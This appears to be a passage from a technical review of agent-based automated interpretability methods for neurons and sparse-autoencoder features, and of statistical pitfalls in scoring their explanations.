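Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, split this loop into four roles and have GPT-5 play all of them. One of their examples is feature 24625 in the language model Qwen3-4b. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes machine-written descriptions of features, describes it as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested this description as follows:

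1. The explainer reads the ten top-activating texts and proposes four explanations.
2. The designer writes texts to test them. If the feature responds to every "n't", it should activate on "won't" and "don't", so SAGE tried both.
3. The analyzer reads the activations, which were zero for both words.
4. The reviewer decides what happens to each explanation. It can accept, reject or refine it, or keep it for now and order a different test to find out why the prediction failed.

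SAGE's final explanation was that the feature activates on the "'t" in "can't". The two test words are good controls because they are also negative contractions ending in "'t" and differ mainly in the verb. Neither the ending nor the negation is enough to activate the feature. Sentences with "cannot" would be a useful further test because they keep the meaning of "can't" but change the spelling.

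The original explanation is too broad because it covers "won't" and "don't", which the unit doesn't respond to. An agent also has to test inputs that its explanation excludes, in case the unit responds to them. SAGE did this for a Gemma 2 2B feature that responds to locks in program code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once. The feature stayed inactive on a sentence about turning the lock on a door.

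### Testing neurons with pictures made on request

MAIA, which a team at MIT introduced in 2024, proposes, tests and revises explanations of neurons in image networks. It is built on GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, and writes short Python programs that call tools. One tool retrieves the 15 ImageNet pictures that activate a neuron most. Others generate pictures from a prompt, edit them according to an instruction, and record results for later rounds. To limit confirmation bias, the team added a tool that sends pictures to a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which describes them without access to MAIA's hypotheses.

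In an example from MIT, MAIA made pictures to test separately whether a neuron responded to facial expressions, chins or neckties. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased the neuron's activation. The face was already there, so it can't explain the increase by itself. Putting a scarf in the same place would help test whether the neuron responds to anything covering the neck. Removing the bow tie would be harder, because MAIA's image editor often fails to remove things and can make unintended changes. MAIA is instructed to ask for replacements instead, such as a plain shirt.

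The team compared MAIA with MILAN, which describes a neuron's top-activating images in one pass, and with human experts who used MAIA's tools. GPT-4 used each label to write prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron and pictures that should not. The table gives the average activation on the pictures that should activate the neuron.

| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
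| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA's lead over MILAN in ResNet-152 comes mostly from the last block of layers, where MAIA averaged 7.10 and MILAN averaged 5.41. In the three blocks before it, the two methods differed by at most 0.04.

GPT-4V is also a much stronger model than the one behind MILAN, so these gains may not come from the experiments. A better comparison, run on a quarter of the neurons, tested MAIA once with only top-activating images and once with only generated images. Using generated images instead of top-activating ones raised average activation from 2.34 to 3.62 in CLIP and from 1.48 to 1.98 in DINO, but only from 3.53 to 3.56 in ResNet-152. MAIA did best when it could use both kinds of image.

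*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports repeating the method with the newer GPT-4o, at a cost of about $65 for 100 neurons of one network and $116 for 100 neurons of another. About 10 neurons in the first network and 20 in the second needed another run because the initial run produced no description.

### Artificial units with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct label for most natural neurons. Researchers can check whether a label predicts further activations, but a label that predicts them well can still leave out half of what the neuron responds to. Researchers write the rule for an artificial unit themselves, so they can compare the agent's answer with it. FIND, an early benchmark of this kind, consisted of functions with known behaviour. According to MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, the agents of the time failed to describe almost half of them accurately.

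The MAIA team built 85 artificial neurons from a program that finds named objects in pictures. Some respond to a single concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, or to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. The neuron's activation is the program's confidence that the concept is there. Human judges saw the true rule with two descriptions and chose the closer one. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73 percent of the time and to one written by human experts 53 percent of the time, so MAIA and the experts were about equal.

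Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, extended the idea from neurons to whole classifiers. They built 130 classifiers that each detect one object but score it lower when a planted condition is missing. For example, a bird detector might score birds lower when there is no beach in the background. Their agent, SAIA, has to discover the condition.

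SAIA works much like MAIA but checks its conclusion before it stops. A separate language model writes prompts for 20 pictures that contain the object, ten that meet the supposed condition and should score high, and ten that don't and should score low. If the two average scores are too close, SAIA looks at the pictures that contradict its conclusion and starts again, for up to ten rounds. In one run, it first concluded that a classifier relied on educational settings to detect teddy bears. The check showed that the highest scores came from pictures of children playing with the bear, whatever the setting, and SAIA revised its hypothesis.

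When the planted condition was strong, a language-model judge preferred SAIA's descriptions to those of each simpler method about 60 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. One of these methods ran a MAIA-style agent ten times and kept the best result, so SAIA's advantage doesn't come only from more attempts.

The team also built ten classifiers, each with two planted conditions. SAIA found both conditions in four of the five classifiers where a high score required both, but in only one of the five where either was enough. The MAIA-style agent did not find both conditions in any of the ten.

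The self-check explains this difference. Suppose a bench detector needs both wood and a beach, and SAIA concludes that it needs wood. Most pictures of wooden benches will be set in parks or gardens and score low, so the check fails and the search continues. If either wood or a beach is enough, every wooden bench scores high and nearly every metal bench scores low, so the incomplete answer passes. Only a metal bench on a beach would contradict it. If 5 percent of pictures of metal benches show a beach, the chance that at least one of the ten pictures expected to score low does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Even then, the conclusion would correctly predict the scores of about 19 of the 20 pictures.

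Without the planted rules, nobody would have known that these answers were incomplete. Li and colleagues also applied SAIA to trained models and report that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognize teachers. Pictures generated from that description got the predicted scores, but one would expect the same result if the classroom were only one of several sufficient cues.

An agent that fails on artificial units is unlikely to do better on natural ones, but success on artificial units is weaker evidence that it will work on natural ones. MAIA's artificial neurons all respond to things that people can name and a detector can find. The team says that the detector can't imitate a neuron that responds to edges, or one that responds to the spokes shared by flowers and bicycle wheels. In ResNet-152's third block, pictures based on the experts' labels produced an average activation of 2.59,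 compared with 1.28 for pictures based on MAIA's labels. This gap is much larger than the one on the artificial neurons, though the experts labelled only about six neurons in that block.

Even the experts' labels failed in the first block, where pictures that fitted the labels activated the neurons less (0.46) than pictures that didn't (0.64). These neurons may have no short description in words, which can't happen with artificial neurons built from descriptions. A harder set of artificial units could imitate known problems of natural ones. For example, a unit could respond to every word that starts with S except "short", like the SAE feature that doesn't respond to this word because a narrower feature does instead.

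### When the score repeats the agent's own test

An agent's final score can exaggerate its success if the score measures what the agent tried to improve. Han and colleagues compared SAGE's explanations with Neuronpedia's on two measures. The results below are averages over three language models and four layers, with ten features from each layer.

| Measure | Neuronpedia | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Generative accuracy: how reliably new text written from the explanation activates the feature | 0.30 | 0.59 |
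| Predictive accuracy: how well the explanation predicts activations on other text | 0.64 | 0.71 |

SAGE nearly doubled generative accuracy, but its loop repeatedly writes text meant to activate the feature, which is the same task this measure scores. The measure also favours narrow explanations. If a feature responds to both "can't" and "cannot", the explanation "can't" can still get a perfect score. Predictive accuracy should reveal at least some of what such an explanation leaves out, but SAGE improved it much less, and not at all in one of the 12 combinations of model and layer.

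The same problem affects LINE, an agent for image neurons that Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) designed to be simpler than MAIA. It keeps a scoreboard of concepts, starting with five ImageNet labels that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. In each of ten rounds, a small language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. For one neuron, the starting label was "pool table", and LINE found that weightlifting activated the neuron more.

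The team evaluated LINE with CoSy, Kopf and colleagues' test, which compares generated pictures of a label with ordinary photographs. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, LINE's labels averaged an area under the ROC curve of 0.97, compared with 0.85 for labels from Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), which describes a neuron's top-activating image regions. For a ResNet50 trained on the scene collection Places365, the figures were 0.94 and 0.84.

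However, CoSy and LINE both reward labels whose generated pictures activate the neuron. The team also used a measure less similar to LINE's method, the correlation between a neuron's activation on each image and a separate model's score for how well the image matches the label. LINE did better than DnD on the ImageNet network (0.081 against 0.066) but worse on the Places365 network (0.036 against 0.057). All of these correlations are low, but the change in ranking suggests that the CoSy scores overstate LINE's lead.

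Maximizing activation also favours narrow labels. LINE's last step combines the three best concepts into a broader one, such as "dog", but returns whichever concept has the highest score. If a neuron's average activation were 4 on pictures of dogs and 6 on pictures of huskies, LINE would return "husky", although "dog" describes the neuron better.

### Counting wins among several hypotheses

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes FeatureExplainer, an agent that puts more emphasis on inputs that should not activate a feature. For every hypothesis, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not. It then ranks the hypotheses on seven measures, including Cohen's d, a t-test, and a language model's judgement of how coherent the hypothesis is. It uses the ranks to choose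 the best hypothesis and the weakest measures to guide the next revision.

The same language model wrote the starting hypothesis after seeing only the top-activating examples. A refined hypothesis ranked above it for 63.5 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that refinement consistently improves on the starting hypothesis.

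These percentages overstate the benefit of refinement because a single starting hypothesis competes with up to four refined ones. If all five were equally good and ranked at random, a refined one would come first 80 percent of the time. After one round, with only two hypotheses, the figure would be 50 percent. The improvement usually appeared in the first or second round, which suggests that some of it is real. Comparing the starting hypothesis with just one refined version, on texts not used in the refinement, would show how much.

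Some individual improvements are more convincing. For one feature, the starting explanation described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting, and every refined version added that the texts were in informal French. Leaving out the language was a large omission, and the correction is easy to verify.

If hypotheses with different meanings end up with similar support, FeatureExplainer flags the feature as having several meanings and reports all the hypotheses instead of choosing one. For one flagged feature, the hypothesis "coding snippets and equations" had an average rank of 2.3 and "terms related to medical research" had 2.6.

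The rule is useful because a single label would hide a feature's second meaning. But ranks are relative, so two poor explanations can also have similar ranks. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando note that all hypotheses perform similarly when a feature is poorly defined. To tell whether a feature has two meanings or just two poor labels, the agent could test code without medical terms and medical text without code. A feature with two meanings should activate on both, while a feature that neither label describes might activate on neither.

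### Alternatives that nobody proposes

All these agents can test only the explanations that a language model generates. Like the first label for the French feature, every refined label mentioned technology or troubleshooting. That may be correct, but French texts about cooking would be an obvious test. In SAIA's benchmark, some classifiers had unusual associations, such as an apron detector that gave higher scores when a man wore the apron. SAIA described these less accurately than more familiar associations. Li and colleagues think the language model's own biases probably limited the hypotheses it generated.

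An agent can also stop testing too soon. In one of MAIA's runs, a generated underwater picture activated a neuron more than any photograph in the dataset. MAIA gave the neuron a label specific to that picture without testing anything more general. This may be partly because MAIA is instructed to revise its hypotheses only when activations are higher than before. A low activation is often more informative when the explanation predicts a high one, because it contradicts the explanation. The fresh copy of GPT-4V that describes the pictures doesn't solve this problem, because MAIA still chooses which pictures to make.

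One remedy is to have another model try to refute the explanation, as in the search for counterexamples to supposed reasoning features. Another is to test many inputs that no model has chosen. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with an agent called DAFI. One of its tools puts every token in the language model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and records which tokens activate the feature. This could reveal that a feature supposedly for days of the week also responds to "Google", even if no one suspected it. The tool would miss responses that need a longer context, although DAFI can change the template.

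### Joining inputs to their effects on the output

DAFI also examines a feature's effect on what the model writes. It describes the inputs that activate the feature, the words that become more likely when the feature is strengthened, and how the two are connected. Liu and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on words about cats and makes words like "cute" and "lovely" more likely. Neither "cats" nor "affection" alone would describe this feature well.

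A language model writes one group of texts that should activate the feature and a second group of closely related texts that should not. The Input score is the harmonic mean of A, the share of the first group that activates the feature, and B, the share of the second group that does not. If the feature activates on 90 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second, A is 0.9, B is 0.6 and the score is 0.72.

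On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI's explanations had an Input score of 91.4 percent and SAGE's had 78.3 percent. But DAFI refines its explanations until they pass a threshold on A and B, which SAGE doesn't optimize directly. DAFI's first drafts, written from Neuronpedia's activating examples, already scored 82.1 percent. The fairest estimate of what refinement contributed is the 9.3-point gain over those drafts, though this still relies on DAFI's own measure. When DAFI started from its token tool instead, refinement raised the score from 72.7 to 88.5 percent.

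To test the output explanation, DAFI strengthens the feature in texts that activate it and records which tokens become more or less likely. The Output score rises when an explanation covers tokens that become more likely and falls when it includes tokens that become less likely. DAFI scored 66.7 percent, compared with 27.8 percent for an earlier method that looks at the changed tokens only once. A language model judges which tokens fit the explanation, and a second model agreed with its pass-or-fail decisions 87.1 percent of the time.

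Among features with reliable explanations for both their inputs and outputs, 70.7 percent had inputs that differed in meaning from their outputs. So for most of these features, a correct explanation of what activates them would be a poor guide to the effect of strengthening them.

An agent may not need to be specially designed for this task. Liu and colleagues gave the same task to Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, with only basic instructions. Without a spending limit, it reached an Input score of 94.0 percent on 25 features, but it used about 17 times as many tokens per feature as DAFI.

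### Searching for the right feature

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) reverses the task by giving an agent a concept instead of a feature. The agent must find the feature that best represents the concept among 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. It writes its own test texts, up to 64 per request, and receives the activations and ranks of features on them. To find a feature for Portuguese, for example, it might compare Portuguese sentences with English sentences about Portugal. It can make any number of requests before it submits one feature.

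The evaluation uses texts that the agent never sees. Some express the concept, some are deliberately confusing alternatives, and some are unrelated. This avoids the main weakness of agents that write their own tests. Tan and colleagues tested ten agents on 20 concepts, three times each, and compared the agents' choices with features selected by experts.

| Measure | Best agent | Experts |
|---|---|---|
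| Rank: how strongly the feature activates on the concept compared with other features | 75.4 | 100 |
| Activation: how well it separates the concept from other texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering: how much strengthening it brings the concept into the model's answers | 31.5 | 57.8 |

Claude Opus 5 scored best on rank, Kimi K3 on activation and Grok 4.6 on steering. The activation score rescales the area under the ROC curve so that chance is 0 and perfect separation is 100. The best agent scored 92.9, an area of about 0.96, and the weakest scored 83.4, an area of about 0.92. Current agents can therefore usually find a feature that distinguishes a concept even from confusing alternatives.

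Agents are less reliable at interpreting their experiments than at designing them. Tan and colleagues found that agents often designed comparisons that could rule out a wrong feature but then misread the measurements. The agents also had trouble separating a concept from the format of the text. For instance, an earnings report has both financial language and a characteristic layout, and a feature could respond to either.

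The large gap in steering is harder to interpret. The agents' testing tool returned only activations and ranks, so they had to choose features without seeing what strengthening them would do. Some of the experts' features came from a public list of features for steering. Letting the agents strengthen their candidates before choosing would show how much of the gap comes from poor judgement and how much from missing information.

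## How thresholds, controls and repeated search change the verdict

An agent can run hundreds of tests on a unit, but someone still has to decide how strong an activation must be to count as a response, what to compare it with, and when to stop looking for errors. Changing one of these decisions can reverse the verdict on the unit.

### Where to set the cut-off

Suppose an experimenter tests a unit on ten sentences. Five contain the concept the unit supposedly responds to and give activations of 10, 7, 4, 3 and 1. The other five are matched controls and give 2, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The unit's maximum on natural text is also 10.

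| The unit counts as active | Concept sentences that activate it | Controls that activate it | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.77 |
| above 2.5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.89 |
| above 5, half of the maximum | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.57 |

With a cut-off of zero, the unit has three false activations and no missed cases, so the label looks too narrow. Raising the cut-off to half of the maximum removes the false activations but produces three missed cases, so the same label looks too broad. The area under the ROC curve does not depend on a cut-off, and its value of 0.94 suggests that the label is nearly right.

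An experimenter can also use two cut-offs. In the search for counterexamples to supposed reasoning features, an activation counted as false only if it was above half of the maximum, and a case counted as missed only if the activation was below 5 percent of the maximum. This unit makes no errors by that standard.

Counting any activation above zero treats a barely active unit like a strongly active one. Huang and colleagues did this in their audit of GPT-2 XL, so some of the false activations behind their average F1 of 0.56 may have been slight. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) counts a whole passage as active if any token has an activation above zero, so longer passages are more likely to count. If a feature activates weakly on 1 percent of tokens for no clear reason, about 28 percent of 32-token passages will count as active (1 − 0.99³²).

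A cut-off at half the maximum excludes most activations, and it excludes a larger share as the dataset grows. If activations follow an exponential distribution, the highest of 1,000 is on average about 7.5 times the mean, and 2.4 percent of activations exceed half of that. The highest of a million is about 14.4 times the mean, and fewer than 0.1 percent exceed half of it. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead takes its positive examples from the upper half of a feature's activations. That share is the same for any dataset, but the test never covers the weaker half.

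In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues found it hard to choose one cut-off that works for all neurons. When they compared scores on neurons with known functions, those that used activation size generally did somewhat better than those that required a cut-off. The calculation that attributed 55 percent of neuron 3b:379's expected activation to curves also used activation size.

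### Random controls and near misses

A control can be random text or a near miss, which shares the test sentences' topic and wording but lacks the concept. Random text makes an easy test. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that most features are active on less than 0.1 percent of the dataset, so a random inactive text is unlikely to contain the token a feature responds to. Such texts can't show whether the feature responds to that token in every context or only in some.

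Suppose a hypothetical feature activates on "bank" only when it means the side of a river, but its label is "the word 'bank'". If one passage in 1,000 contains the word, the chance that it appears in at least one of 50 random controls is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 percent, so the label usually predicts every control correctly. If the controls are instead 50 inactive sentences that use "bank" to mean a lender, the label mispredicts all of them. In a test that also includes 50 activating sentences, this change of controls lowers the label's accuracy from 100 to 50 percent.

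Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, argue that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and to overlook features with several meanings. They select control sentences by similarity, because close controls are better at refuting a wrong explanation. They also split each feature's description into components and refine it repeatedly. They report that both changes improved explanations, and that scoring with close controls exposed biases in existing methods.

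Researchers can find near misses for thousands of features by pairing features that have similar directions in the SAE. A text that activates one feature but not the other is a near miss for the second. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* cites earlier work in which a significant fraction of explanations could not distinguish such pairs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores each explanation on up to 50 random inactive texts and again on up to 50 near misses. Reporting the two scores separately shows how much of an explanation's success depends on the random texts being easy controls.

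*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) instead compares each feature with the features that most often activate on the same texts. A language model reads the explanation and rates how well it fits one text for the feature and one for its competitor. The score is the share of pairs in which the feature's text gets the higher rating. The paper also proposes a correction that takes less computation, which divides an explanation's ordinary score by the number of features that share the explanation. In one collection, this would divide the score for "plural nouns" by 101. This penalty is crude because it would be the same for a feature that responds to all plural nouns and one that responds only to "dogs".

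Near misses chosen because the unit doesn't activate on them can reveal missed cases, as they did for "bank", but not false activations. Finding those requires choosing texts by their content, without looking at the activations. Scores on near misses are also hard to compare across SAEs, because a wider SAE often has more closely related features, which may make its near misses harder.

### Random units and random autoencoders

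Even against good controls, a high score may not be unusual, because a meaningless unit might get the same score. Huang and colleagues tested whether explanations were specific to their own neurons by checking whether they also fit random neurons. Another check is to write explanations for random units and score them the same way. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using SAEs with a random component.

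An SAE feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. The team trained three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions keep their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, and training changes only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

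The baselines scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Scores were also close on tests of how well individual features correspond to known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and of targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on such tests are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

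The soft-frozen SAE, which matched the original SAEs most closely on interpretability, isn't very random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that value. Two random directions in this layer of Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could therefore have moved these features a long way towards meaningful directions. Training also determined when the features activate in both decoder baselines. The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for tests with inputs, because it leaves the least room to learn which inputs activate a feature.

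The team also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred much more often than others. Four types of SAE each accounted for about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them. Even an accurate label for an SAE feature doesn't show that the network has a corresponding feature.

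### Searching until something fails

Few units track a concept perfectly, so a long enough search will find errors in almost any of them. Suppose a good unit responds wrongly to 5 percent of texts, and an agent rejects a unit after finding three counterexamples. In n independent attempts, the chance that it rejects the good unit is

1 − 0.95ⁿ − n(0.05)(0.95)ⁿ⁻¹ − [n(n − 1)/2](0.05)²(0.95)ⁿ⁻²

The chance is about 0.1 percent for 5 attempts, 1 percent for 10 and 58 percent for 60. The search that rejected all 248 supposed reasoning features allowed up to 50 texts of each kind, which gives a 46 percent chance. It required three counterexamples of each kind, which lowers the chance to about 21 percent if the two are independent.

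Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that sees its results can write variations on whatever worked. It will probably succeed more often than this calculation suggests, and its three counterexamples may be versions of the same mistake.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of attempts in advance and report how many succeed. Three counterexamples in five attempts and three in 60 look the same in a list of examples, but the error rates are 60 percent and 5 percent.

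The experimenter can also use the search only to form a hypothesis, such as "this feature responds to first-person planning", and then test it on fresh texts. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* requires researchers to register their prediction before anyone generates the test data.

Another remedy is to run the same search on units known to be good. If the search rejects 95 percent of bad units but also 60 percent of good ones, a rejection multiplies the odds that a unit is bad by only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. If it rejected only 5 percent of good units, the factor would be 19.

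Some statistical methods also remain valid when researchers check results as they arrive. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops a method for experiments that researchers monitor in progress or direct towards suspected failures. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera) tests features by ablating them and lets researchers stop at any sample size without raising the false positive rate. Both methods concern changes to a model's internal activations, but similar statistics would work for a search over inputs.

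One such method works like a series of bets. The experimenter starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the unit's error rate is 20 percent, against the claim that it is at most 5 percent. Each error multiplies the stake by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each correct response multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. If the claim is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, no matter how long the search continues. Three errors in the first five texts bring the stake to at least 45, so the experimenter can reject the claim, but three errors spread evenly over 60 texts leave the stake below 0.01.

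The guarantee assumes that each new text has at most a 5 percent chance of causing an error, whatever happened before. An agent that learns where a good unit fails would violate this assumption. So the experimenter still needs to run the agent on good units to find out what error rate to expect.

### Scores that don't fall when the label is wrong

A score should fall when someone replaces a correct label with a worse one. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores on vision and language models, both by deleting half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, and by adding as many false labels as there were true ones, which makes it too broad. The table shows how often some of these scores fell noticeably.

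| Score | Label too narrow | Label too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| ROC area, with the label predicting whether the unit activates | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| ROC area, with the activation predicting the label | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation on top-activating and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
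| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Only five scores passed: correlation on all inputs, F1, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union. Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both contain the concept and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either. Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing as necessary but not sufficient.

Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit activates on exactly 100 of 100,000 inputs, and its label covers those 100 plus 100 others. Only half of the labelled inputs activate the unit, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. But the area under the ROC curve, with the label as predictor, falls only from 1 to 0.9995, because the 100 extra inputs are a tiny share of the 99,900 that don't activate the unit.

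Choosing half of the inputs for their high activation makes correlation behave more like recall, which doesn't drop when a label is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues say this explains how GPT-4's explanations could have high correlations but a much lower F1 in Huang and colleagues' test.

Generated inputs have the opposite weakness, because the experimenter has not checked which other inputs may also contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests based only on generated inputs are limited to scores that favour narrow labels. CoSy's two scores and MAIA's comparison of average activations both favour narrow labels. To detect a label that is too narrow, the experimenter also needs to check whether it applies to natural inputs that activate the unit.

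### Rating images across the whole activation range

Correlation passes both checks, but calculating it exactly requires a label for every input. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (also titled *Beyond Top Activations*), Oikarinen and colleagues estimated it from 90 images per explanation. They mostly chose images that affect the correlation strongly, using the neuron's activation and a prediction of whether the label applies from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. They then weighted the images to correct for the uneven selection. Random selection would have required about 30 times as many images for the same accuracy.

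The raters saw 15 images at a time and selected those that contained the concept. They were wrong about 13 percent of the time, which matters a great deal for rare concepts. If 100 of 10,000 images contain a concept, a rater correctly selects 87 of them and wrongly selects 1,287 others, so only about 6 percent of the selected images contain it. If two such raters make independent errors, about 31 percent of the images they both select contain it. The team therefore combined the ratings with a prior probability that the concept was present. In one version, this prior came from SigLIP, and in the other it was the same for every image. The SigLIP version needed only about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy. Together with the selection of images, this reduced the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720.

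One study compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image networks. Linear Explanations, which chooses the concepts that best predict a neuron's activation across its whole range, had the highest average correlation, 0.19. CLIP-Dissect had 0.16, and MAIA, INVERT and DnD each had about 0.12. The researchers think MAIA and DnD did poorly partly because they focus on high activations, so their labels don't describe the weaker ones.

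A correlation of 0.19 accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in a neuron's activation. Rating errors probably lowered the correlation, but when SigLIP replaced the raters, the best single-concept labels still had average correlations of only 0.24 and 0.30 in the two networks. The ranking of methods is less certain because Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to choose its labels. With the same prior for every image, Linear Explanations still came first in both networks, but its lead over the next method was about 1.2 standard errors, assuming the two averages are independent.

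### From activation differences to effects on the output

Researchers often select SAE features whose activations correlate with a behaviour, then strengthen or ablate them to change that behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows mathematically why this can fail.

In one example, two internal values are always equal, but only the second affects the output. The first predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it alone has no effect. Ordinary inputs can't reveal this because the two values never differ on them. The same problem affects any score calculated only from observed activations and outputs, including correlations and differences in means.

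Guo and colleagues estimate the effect of a small intervention from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes:

α = E[Δ · ∇F]

Here Δ is the change to the activations, ∇F is the gradient of the output F, and E is the average over prompts. α was compared with the prediction of a linear probe, a straight line fitted to a feature's activation and the model's output. The experiments covered four language models and eleven tasks, such as recalling a country's capital or language. For features selected by one discovery method, the median α was only 2.8 to 4.6 percent of the probe's prediction. For small changes, α almost exactly matched the measured effects.

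When the team ablated single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91 to 97 percent of cases with a measurable effect, while the probe did so in only 17 to 35 percent. The probe scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing partly because it often predicted no change, which counted as wrong. It often predicted no change because it read only the last token, and many of the features were active only at earlier ones.

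Editing an input, such as by removing snow from a photograph, changes many units at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one unit. Gradient estimates were still good when the change was as large as a feature's maximum activation, but at five times that size, most were off by more than half. For changes that large, the experimenter has to make the change and measure the result.
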